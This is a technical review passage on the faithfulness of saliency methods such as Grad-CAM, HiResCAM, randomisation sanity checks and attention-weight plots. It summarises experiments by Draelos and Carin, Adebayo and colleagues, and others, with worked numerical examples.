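In the example, HiResCAM gives −4, 6, 0 and 0. It multiplies gradient by input, using the last feature maps as the input instead of the pixels. The HiResCAM proof covers any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. Such a network computes a class score by multiplying each cell's value by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. The gradient for a cell is its weight, so HiResCAM's products are the same ones that are added to make the score. A cell is therefore positive on the map exactly when it raised the score.

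The guarantee applies only to the last convolutional layer, and only in networks with this ending. VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has the guarantee there. Standard ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet models pool their last feature maps, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps at that layer. The error in the four-cell example therefore cannot arise in these widely used networks when the map comes from the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM.

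They measured how far each method's maps were from the true contributions in these altered networks. The distance was zero for HiResCAM in all 20 object categories, as the proof guarantees, and above zero for Grad-CAM in every category. They then showed crowd workers the two maps for the same photograph side by side, without naming the methods, for 250 image-category pairs from the ResNet. Five people answered each of three questions about every pair, giving 3,750 answers. Workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight smoother or rounder in all 20 categories, more focused on the named object in 18, and bigger in 16. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM highlight. For potted plants, 22% called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 68% the HiResCAM highlight. In one potted plant photograph, the Grad-CAM map suggested that the network had used only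 the plant, whereas HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had also raised the score.

The workers did not say which map they would trust, but most people would expect a good explanation to show a smooth patch centred on the right object. Here, such patches usually came from the method that misstated the contributions. Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should judge an explanation by how much it overlaps the object. A network may recognise a train by the tracks or a boat by the water, and a faithful map should then highlight those surroundings.

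Their objection applies to how Selvaraju and colleagues settled some design choices in Grad-CAM, by drawing a box around the highlighted area and checking it against the labelled object. The box was wrong for 59.65% of photographs when Grad-CAM dropped negative values and for 74.98% when it kept them. That is a good reason to drop negative values when the aim is to find objects, but it is not evidence about whether the remaining highlights show what the network used.

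Draelos and Carin also applied both methods to a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. In their examples of two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject a network that was using the right organ. Draelos and Carin chose these scans as illustrations, so they show that the error can occur with a real medical model, but not how often.

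### A network that could not use the bottom of the image

It is hard to tell when a heatmap is wrong, because normally nobody knows which parts of an image a trained network used. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) addressed this by building a network that could not use a particular part of the image. They modified VGG-16 so that its 14 by 14 feature maps fed directly into the first fully connected layer, and fixed that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero. They then trained the network on the standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

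Cutting off nine of the fourteen rows of cells stopped only the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, from affecting the output. The lowest remaining row of cells, the fifth, lies over pixel rows 65 to 80, but its receptive fields extend down to row 170. The network's first guess was still right for 66.5% of photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the cut. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think accuracy fell only slightly because the photographs in this collection usually have their subject in the centre.

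They tested the heatmaps on 200 images with one animal in the usable part and another of the same species in the unusable strip. Half were composites of two photographs, and the other half came from an image generator prompted for one animal stacked on top of another. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole image. The correct result is zero. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated images.

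A map with the same value everywhere would score 49% on this measure, which is not a share of the total colour. Grad-CAM therefore gave the strip less importance than such a map would have, but a viewer would still have seen highlights on an animal that could not have influenced the answer.

Six other methods in the CAM family also highlighted the strip, with averages from 18.5% to 55.8%. Two of them find the weight of each feature map without gradients. Score-CAM reruns the network on altered inputs, and Ablation-CAM reruns it with that map switched off. Like Grad-CAM, both apply a single weight to the whole feature map, which is the likely source of the error. The cells in the bottom rows still respond to the second animal, and a weight based on the upper rows is applied to them too.

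HiResCAM scored zero because the gradients for the disconnected cells are zero. Its maps were exact for the cells, but enlarging them to fit the photograph caused the opposite problem. The enlarged maps were blank from pixel row 89 down, or over 61% of the image, although everything above row 171 could affect the output. Draelos and Carin call enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, but here it left about 80 rows of usable pixels dark.

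Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer. They disconnect the lower half of the image and give all the other weights random values, as at the start of training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the Grad-CAM value is positive on average wherever the image isn't black, including in the disconnected half. This happens because random weights are negative as often as positive, so the weighted sum averages zero. Grad-CAM then drops the negative values, which leaves a positive average.

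The theorem describes an untrained network, and no engineer would deliberately cut off part of an image in practice. In an ordinary network with fully connected layers, the weights at different positions differ less drastically, so the error may well be smaller. The standard ResNet gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, which rules out this kind of cut. Still, the experiment shows that a network can be reasonably accurate and produce sensible-looking Grad-CAM maps even when some of the highlighted area has no effect on the output. The randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* don't detect this problem, because they check whether a map changes when the model's weights do, and Grad-CAM passes them.

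### The original evidence for faithfulness

Selvaraju and colleagues ran their own direct test, comparing Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation averaged 0.254, where 1 would mean that both maps ranked the patches in the same order. Guided backpropagation reached 0.168, CAM 0.208, and c-MWP, another method that passes the class score back through the network, 0.220. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. Much of their remaining evidence concerns what people can do with the maps, including a study of users' trust and a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses by face and hair.

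The comparison supports the ranking, but a correlation of 0.254 is low. If occlusion is the standard, a patch's position in the Grad-CAM order only weakly predicts how much covering it would change the score.

Occlusion may not be a fair standard, though. CAM divides a network's class score exactly among its cells, yet its correlation with occlusion was only 0.208. Covering a patch alters every cell whose receptive field includes it, and covered patches rarely appear in the training images. The result also depends on patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Grad-CAM and occlusion probably disagree partly because they measure different things, and the correlation can't show how much of the disagreement is Grad-CAM's error.

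Grad-CAM still found the dog and the cat in the altered photograph that the classifier labelled "airliner", but this is weaker evidence. The alteration reduced the probability of "boxer" from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, so the class score for "airliner" exceeded the one for "boxer" by about 46. Finding the animals is consistent with Grad-CAM's formula, because the score for "boxer" can still depend on the dog's part of the image however far it falls below another score. Rescaling then gives the map a bright centre whatever the size of the score.

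The unscaled values, which viewers of an ordinary heatmap never see, contain some of the missing information. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues treated a category as absent if the highest value on its map fell below a threshold. Otherwise, they checked whether the highest point lay on the right object. Grad-CAM was correct in 70.58% of cases and c-MWP in 60.30%.

Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps of the altered photograph only for the two animals. A map for "airliner", the model's actual answer, would have been the most useful for testing whether Grad-CAM marks the places the model used. The "boxer" map highlighted the dog, which is evidence that Grad-CAM can locate a named object. This result doesn't show whether Grad-CAM can locate the part of the image that led to a wrong answer, which matters to anyone who uses heatmaps to investigate errors.

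### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies rely mostly on the deletion and insertion tests. Deletion removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first, so a smaller area under the curve of the model's confidence is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores those parts first, so a larger area is better.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, in which Grad-CAM clearly beat random deletion, also tested Grad-CAM++. This variant uses a weighted average of the positive gradients instead of a plain average of all gradients. Its maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and somewhat beyond. The tighter maps did worse, with a deletion area of 0.110 against 0.081 (lower is better) and an insertion area of 0.774 against 0.888 (higher is better). When the researchers kept only the highlighted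 region, the model's confidence fell by an average of 97.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% for Grad-CAM. They conclude that the network used the whole hand.

Tests that keep only the highlighted region favour larger maps because these preserve more of the picture. Deletion and insertion tests are better evidence because they depend only on the order of the scores. In Draelos and Carin's comparison, larger maps were usually less accurate, so the size of the highlighted region is a poor guide to how faithful a map is.

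*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found much less support for Grad-CAM in networks that detect defects. The maps looked smooth and plausible, but removing the highlighted pixels reduced the model's confidence about as fast as removing pixels at random. On a ResNet, the deletion area, which is lower when confidence falls faster, was 0.486 for Grad-CAM and 0.498 for random order. On a DenseNet, Grad-CAM did slightly worse than random, at 0.544 compared with 0.508.

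The study attributes the errors to Grad-CAM, which it says does not closely reflect how these networks reach their decisions. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the algebra if the networks had their standard endings and the maps came from the last convolutional layer, because Grad-CAM then gives the exact positive contributions of the cells. The errors would have to arise between the cells and the pixels, through enlargement and wide receptive fields, or in the deletion test itself.

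Deletion tests have a known weakness. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Poppi and colleagues devised a deliberately absurd map, called Fake-CAM, that outscored leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness. The review says this happens because the altered images can differ so much from the training images that the model's response to them reveals little about its normal behaviour. The industrial study set deleted pixels to zero, which could have obscured a real difference. It cannot have hidden every difference, because the same procedure gave a method based on attention weights a score of 0.221 on a small vision transformer, compared with 0.480 for random order. But that was a different network, so the result doesn't show that the attention method would have done better on the ResNet.

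Experimenters can also train a model to depend on a planted feature. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model trained on images in which a marker in a fixed place went with one class. The model was right for 98% of images with the marker and 63% of those without it. On images with the marker, Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the marker every time, and a gradient saliency map's highest point fell there in 96% of cases. On images without the marker, Grad-CAM's highest point still fell on the marker's usual place in 92% of cases, and the saliency map's did in 56%.

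The textbook counts this highlight in Grad-CAM's favour, since the model depends on that place even when it has no marker. This is fair in one sense, because adding a marker there could change the answer. An engineer who already suspects that the model relies on the marker would find the highlight a useful confirmation. Anyone else would see a bright patch over ordinary background and might reasonably conclude that something in the background had raised the score.

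### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Vision transformers raise a further difficulty, because they have no convolutional feature maps at the end. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. It usually adds an extra token from which it reads the class. To apply Grad-CAM, a program typically discards the extra token, arranges the others in the order of the patches, and treats each position in the lists as a feature map. An image 224 pixels wide with patches of 16 pixels again gives a 14 by 14 grid, so the heatmap looks much like one from VGG-16.

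Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that Grad-CAM can take its numbers from several places in the network, such as the tokens before an attention layer, the attention weights or the output of a later step. Each choice gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. They examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted it, so readers often can't tell what the colours measure.

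The link between a cell and a location is also looser in a transformer than in a convolutional network. Each attention layer can bring information from any patch into any token, so a token's receptive field can cover the whole image after one layer. Wall and colleagues note that deeper tokens often lose the strictly local structure of convolutional feature maps, and that displaying tokens in a grid doesn't imply that the transformer represents space that way. A bright cell shows where the token started, but the information that made the token important may have come from elsewhere in the image.

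Grad-CAM did well in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which compared several methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. The researchers removed patches in different ways, including painting them black and attention masking, which stops the network from using a patch at all, so nothing unfamiliar takes its place.

| Order of patches | Deletion, painted black (lower is better) | Deletion, attention masking (lower is better) | Insertion, attention masking (higher is better) |
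| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

Grad-CAM's scores barely differ from those of random order when the test uses black patches, but are much better when it uses attention masking. A poor result from a deletion test that fills in a fixed colour, as in the industrial study, may therefore be due more to the test than to the map.

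HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on all three measures. This does not contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, which does not cover this network, but it does count against using HiResCAM as a general replacement for Grad-CAM. The evidence comes from one task, 116 test scans and a model that was right only 57% of the time. The researchers argue that a faithful map should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one, though they leave open whether the ranking would hold for better models.

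In the deletion test with attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method that combines attention weights and gradients across layers, both scored 0.336. Yet their maps differed noticeably on scans without a lesion. A good average deletion score is evidence that a method tends to rank influential patches highly, but it does not show which of two differing maps to trust about the places the model used in a particular scan.

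## Whether a saliency map depends on what the model learned

While a deletion test alters the image, another test keeps the image the same and replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which erases what the model learned. If the saliency map barely changes, it is doubtful that the map ever showed what the trained model used, even if the highlights fit the object neatly.

### Two ways to remove what a model has learned

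In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The weight-randomisation test starts with a trained network, a photograph and its saliency map. The tester gives random weights to the layer nearest the output, recomputes the map for the same photograph, and compares it with the original. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, this took 17 steps. The researchers repeated the test on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomising one layer at a time, with the others intact, gave similar results.

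The shuffled-label test compares the maps of two networks of the same design, one trained on the true labels and one on shuffled labels. After shuffling, a picture of a handwritten 3 may carry the label 7. The tester trains the second network until it gives the assigned label for more than 95% of the training pictures. The network can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If both networks produced the same maps, the maps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

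The researchers compared maps by eye and with several measures. These included the rank correlation between the scores, computed with and without their signs, and structural similarity, which compares two pictures patch by patch.

### Results by method

Plain gradients and SmoothGrad passed both tests. The Grad-CAM maps also changed as the weights became random, and they broke up into disconnected patches in the network trained on shuffled labels. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, though, because on Inception v3 its maps had about the same high structural similarity to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. This may be because two soft blobs look alike in most small patches, wherever their centres are.

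The two methods that failed were Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to add fine detail. Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in either method's maps on any network, however many layers they randomised. Training on shuffled labels did change the Guided Backpropagation maps somewhat, but most of the digit still had positive scores, so the maps would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

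For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, and the maps were still similar by measures that ignore sign. With the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The scores therefore depended on what the network had learned, but the usual way of drawing them hid this. The fault the test found in these two methods is mainly in how the maps are drawn, which concerns the first premise.

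### Edges without a model

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training and no classifier, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Most objects in photographs have clear edges, so a viewer who expects an explanation can easily mistake an edge picture for one.

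For gradient times input, arithmetic accounts for much of the resemblance. Take four pixels, two of them black (0) and two of them lit:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

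The two networks' gradients are unrelated, and the scores of both lit pixels have changed sign. But the absolute values of the scores are 0, 0, 2, 1 for the trained network and 0, 0, 1, 3 for the random one, so both maps show two dark pixels followed by two bright ones, just like the image.

This effect was at the centre of a dispute before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had claimed that maps from random and trained networks look similar and score as similar when measured. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to devise Integrated Gradients, replied that nearly 80% of a typical image in the digit collection is black, and that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. Two maps of the same digit therefore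 agree on most pixels, however different the networks are.

Across 50 images of digits, the absolute Integrated Gradients scores kept a rank correlation close to 1 with their original values as the network's weights were randomised. The correlation dropped to about 0.4 when Sundararajan and Taly counted only the lit pixels. Multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave almost the same correlation, 0.42, so the remaining agreement came from the image. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation was 0.0. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero. They claimed only that the experiment had failed to show that Integrated Gradients is untrustworthy.

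Multiplication by the input cannot be the whole explanation, because edges can appear in a map of gradients alone. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel is

∂S/∂x = Σ a × w, over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel

Here w is the filter weight that lands on the pixel when the filter is in a given position, and a is 1 if the filter's response in that position is positive and 0 otherwise. In an evenly lit area, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some responses are positive and others are not, so the gradient changes. The edge therefore shows up even if the filter's weights are random. The researchers suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

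*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found the same problem in other methods that, like Guided Backpropagation, pass the output back through the network by modified rules. For all eight methods it examined except DeepLIFT, the maps did not depend on the weights of the later layers. The affected methods include LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. Later layers combine simple features into evidence for particular classes, so a map that doesn't depend on them should look much the same whichever class it is meant to explain.

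### Whether the test images decided the result

The weight-randomisation test assumes that a map should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that whether it should change depends on the images. Each image in the digit collection contains only a digit, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network that responds to the image at all will respond to the digit too. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, and their similarity would not count against the method. They think the same could happen with the standard photographs, which usually show one centred object.

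In statistical terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and what the test images contain. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on the map of an image x as an average over many tasks t:

Σ over t of [map from a network trained on t − map from a random network] × Pr(t given x)

The original test used only the ordinary task for each image dataset. Yona and Greenfeld designed other tasks in which a trained network would have to use something that a network with random weights would not single out. They used these tasks to compare plain gradients with Guided Backpropagation.

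In one task, they took half the digits, cut off the bottom half of each, and trained a network to say whether a digit was whole. For an intact digit, the Guided Backpropagation map from this network differed clearly from the random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Each saliency method highlighted whichever object determined the label. Finally, they placed two photographs side by side, one from a group of categories that included espresso and one from a group that included baboons. The correct label was always the category of the photograph from the espresso group. After the network was trained to about 77% accuracy, its maps were positive only on the espresso, while those of a random network were positive on both photographs.

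These experiments refute the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, because a method that ignored the model could not have found the espresso. But the evidence is a set of example maps from tasks that Yona and Greenfeld built for the purpose. The original finding still holds for ordinary pictures of one object, where a Guided Backpropagation map looks much the same before and after training. Most people who use heatmaps look at pictures of that kind, and they cannot tell from such a map whether the network has learned anything.

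Confounding also doesn't explain why plain gradients passed, since Adebayo and colleagues tested them on the same networks and images. If the digit is the right thing to highlight for both the trained and the random network, a good method should have produced similar maps for both and failed the test. Either plain gradients are more sensitive to training, or something else made their maps change.

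Yona and Greenfeld set the shuffled-label test aside, but their objection seems to apply to it too. A network that memorises random labels for digits can still use only the digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct.

### Later revisions of the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) offer an answer to the puzzle about plain gradients: noisy maps score well. Structural similarity includes a term for how far two patches vary together. If one map is random noise, that term and the similarity both average close to zero. Low similarity counts as a good result in this test, so a map of random dots would get an excellent score while explaining nothing. Plain gradients in deep networks are statistically much like noise, so part of their apparent sensitivity to training may be noise that would differ between any two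 networks.

Randomising from the top also changes less than it seems to. The lower layers keep their trained weights until the end, and if they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark until the lower layers are randomised. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, then under random weights the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of overtaking a positive contribution from the stronger one. Many modern networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised a single layer in a ResNet, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The map hardly changed either, as should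 happen when the scores stay similar.

They then ranked methods by a different test, replacing the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and recording how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the weight-randomisation test. Several members of the group, including Binder, had developed LRP. The group accepts that covering parts of an image is an imperfect test too. They recommend using randomisation as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights affect the map at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

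The result also depends on the network. According to Binder and colleagues, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) found that the same method could perform very differently when the model and task changed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found similar variation among object detectors, which are networks that locate and name several objects in a picture. They tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, on three detectors, and scored by eye how much the maps changed on 15 images. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On the older Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1.

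Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from plain gradients only at ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, and this detector has none. On Faster R-CNN, the random network produced a chequerboard pattern that raised the structural similarity even as the pattern moved across the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, and they also found differences between object classes. Because there were so few images and the scores were given by eye, the exact numbers matter less than the differences between detectors. An engineer therefore can't assume that a method that passed on one network will pass on another.

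Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked with Binder on the earlier criticism, tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In their smoothed version, the tester averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing networks, and randomises the network's layers from the bottom up. This removed some of the advantage that plain gradients and SmoothGrad had gained from noise. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet, so noise explained part, but not most, of the difference between methods on this measure.

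Their other version drops the comparison of two maps altogether. It asks whether a map becomes more disorderly when all the weights are random:

(entropy after randomising − entropy before) / entropy before

To compute the entropy, a program sorts a map's scores into bins. Entropy is zero if all the scores fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly across the bins. A positive result means the map lost structure along with the network. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 result. No method was best in all four combinations of network and data, and in some, purely random scores ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

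Hedström and colleagues report that randomisation changed the output of all ten methods at least somewhat, so every method, including Guided Backpropagation, passed the yes-or-no check. But they judge that all ten scored poorly in absolute terms. The tests were only moderately reliable. The original and revised versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 means that a test is unaffected by trivial disturbances and responds to serious ones. The revised versions usually scored higher, though often by less than the margin of error.

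Broad comparisons of methods have not produced a stable ranking since. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from their experiments that existing measures do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison, because each has built-in assumptions. The reversals between randomisation and occlusion and the dependence of deletion results on what replaces the deleted pixels both fit that conclusion. An engineer who reads that a method came first in a benchmark needs to know which measure and network the benchmark used.

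### What a pass is evidence for

Passing both tests shows that a map is sensitive to the model, but not that the map is correct. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and colour the pixels according to its output. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture, so the program would pass both tests with excellent scores, although its colours have no connection with how the network handles the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore presents the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

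Researchers still sometimes read more into a randomisation test than it shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, a vision transformer whose output can be traced to patches of the image. When its developers randomised the network's layers, the new maps had little in common with the originals. They took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The design of HiT may give other reasons to believe that, but the randomisation result supports only the claim that training affects the maps. To test whether the model uses the highlighted regions, researchers would have to change those regions in the image, or try the method on a network where they know in advance which regions it can use.

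If a saliency map doesn't change when the network's weights are randomized, the method may ignore the weights, the picture may hide changes of sign, or the random network may still respond to the same object. The easiest way to distinguish these explanations is to compare signed scores from the trained and randomized networks on images that contain several objects. If the map still doesn't change, the method is a poor choice for finding out what a network has learned.

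### Fragile maps and unstable models

The randomisation tests look for maps that fail to change when they should, but maps can also change when they shouldn't. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, showed that slightly altering an image can produce a very different map while the classifier gives the same answer. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, by Kindermans and colleagues, does something similar with the model, using the shift in pixel coding that alters some maps but no predictions. This fragility matters most when somebody has a motive to produce a reassuring map, but it also affects honest users, because a little camera noise could have given them a different explanation.

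One reply is that some of the instability comes from the model, so a faithful map has to reproduce it. A gradient can change sharply where the class score barely changes. Suppose the class score depends on one pixel x as x + 0.01 × sin(1000x). The score stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its gradient is 1 + 10 × cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Two images that look identical can then have correct gradients of opposite sign.

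Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, make the connection exact for a network with a single layer, where the score is a smooth function H of a weighted sum of the pixels. If x′ is a slightly altered copy of the image x, then

size of the change in the gradient map ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

The factor H″ measures how sharply the score curve bends, ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the alteration. A model with a gently bending score curve and small weights must have stable gradient maps. A similar bound holds for Integrated Gradients. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, so the researchers tested those networks experimentally.

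Researchers retrained networks on images altered to cause mistakes, a technique called adversarial training, which makes predictions less sensitive to small changes. After this training, the maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the images. However, they changed more relative to the change in the class score, so they could shift even when the score barely moved. For plain gradients on pictures of clothing, this relative instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Blurring some of the network's internal feature maps during training lowered it to 11.77.

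These results partly support the reply, since only the training changed and the explanation formula stayed the same. But sharp bends in the model don't explain every fragile map. They are not the cause, for example, when the shift in pixel coding alters a map. And even when a map accurately shows an erratic slope, it is a poor basis for a general statement about why the network chose a label, because a nearly identical image with the same label would support a different statement.

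The training that made the maps steadier also made the network less accurate. On a set of ordinary photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3% with normal training to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% with the added blurring. Bhusal and colleagues found that 65 participants rated the smoothed maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but those maps describe the retrained network. An engineer who needs to understand the normally trained network still has only its unstable maps.

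## What attention plots show

Attention weights show how an attention layer mixed its inputs, but not how much each input affected the output. For attention plots, the second premise, that the scores show what the trained model used, is therefore true only in a narrow sense. It can seem true by definition because the model itself computes the weights and uses them to produce its output, whereas a gradient or occlusion map comes from a separate calculation run on the finished model.

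### From queries and keys to a weighted sum

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called a vector. From the vector at each position, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, using three grids of learned weights. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j it can draw on, by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It then turns these match scores into positive weights that add up to one:

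αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ · kₙ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query. If three words have match scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 after the division by √d, the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The output at position i is the sum of the values in those proportions:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × vⱼ

The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values carry the information that the layer passes on. An attention plot shows only the weights. One set of queries, keys and values makes up a head. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, has many layers, each of which runs several heads in parallel. A typical plot shades each word of a text by the weight that one head in one layer gives it when computing the output at one position.

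The name "attention" can lead readers to read more into these plots than they show. *Cognitive Functions of the Brain* (2019) describes human attention as concentrating on one aspect of information while ignoring others, and as allocating limited processing resources. An attention layer is partly similar, since a larger weight for one word leaves less for the rest. But it computes a key and a value for every word, and the formula gives no word a weight of exactly zero. A large weight also doesn't mean that the word matters to the task. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls the weights "a direct indication" of what is most important to a model, but then describes the dispute over that claim.

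### How the brightest word can contribute least

Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of what one attention layer passes on from three words. The third column shows how much each word's value would change the score if its attention weight were 1.

| Word | Attention weight | Value's effect at full weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
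| Third | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

The score is 0.47. The first word is by far the brightest in the plot but contributes least. The second contributes most, though its attention weight is less than a third of the first word's. The plot doesn't show that the third word lowered the score for the class.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that includes the missing information. In a real model, the values are vectors, so their direction matters as well as their size:

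cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

Here oᵢ is the layer's output, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and vⱼ is the value after the layer's final multiplication by learned weights. The cosine is positive if the value points in roughly the same direction as the output and negative if it points the other way. The results add up to one, and in the example they are 0.15, 1.28 and −0.43. They are shares of one layer's output, which later layers may amplify or cancel.

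The first word does matter in another way, because erasing it would change the score more than erasing the second word. If someone erased the first word and rescaled the other two weights to add up to one, those weights would rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the score would jump from 0.47 to 1.33. Erasing the second word instead would lower the score to −0.16. The first word's large weight held the score down by leaving little weight for the second. Whether the first word counts as important therefore depends on whether importance means how much it added to the score or how much the score would change without it.

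### Agreement with other measures of importance

In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights showed which words were responsible for a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They trained models on ten collections of text, for tasks ranging from judging film reviews to recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. Their main models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions, then combine the results with a single attention layer.

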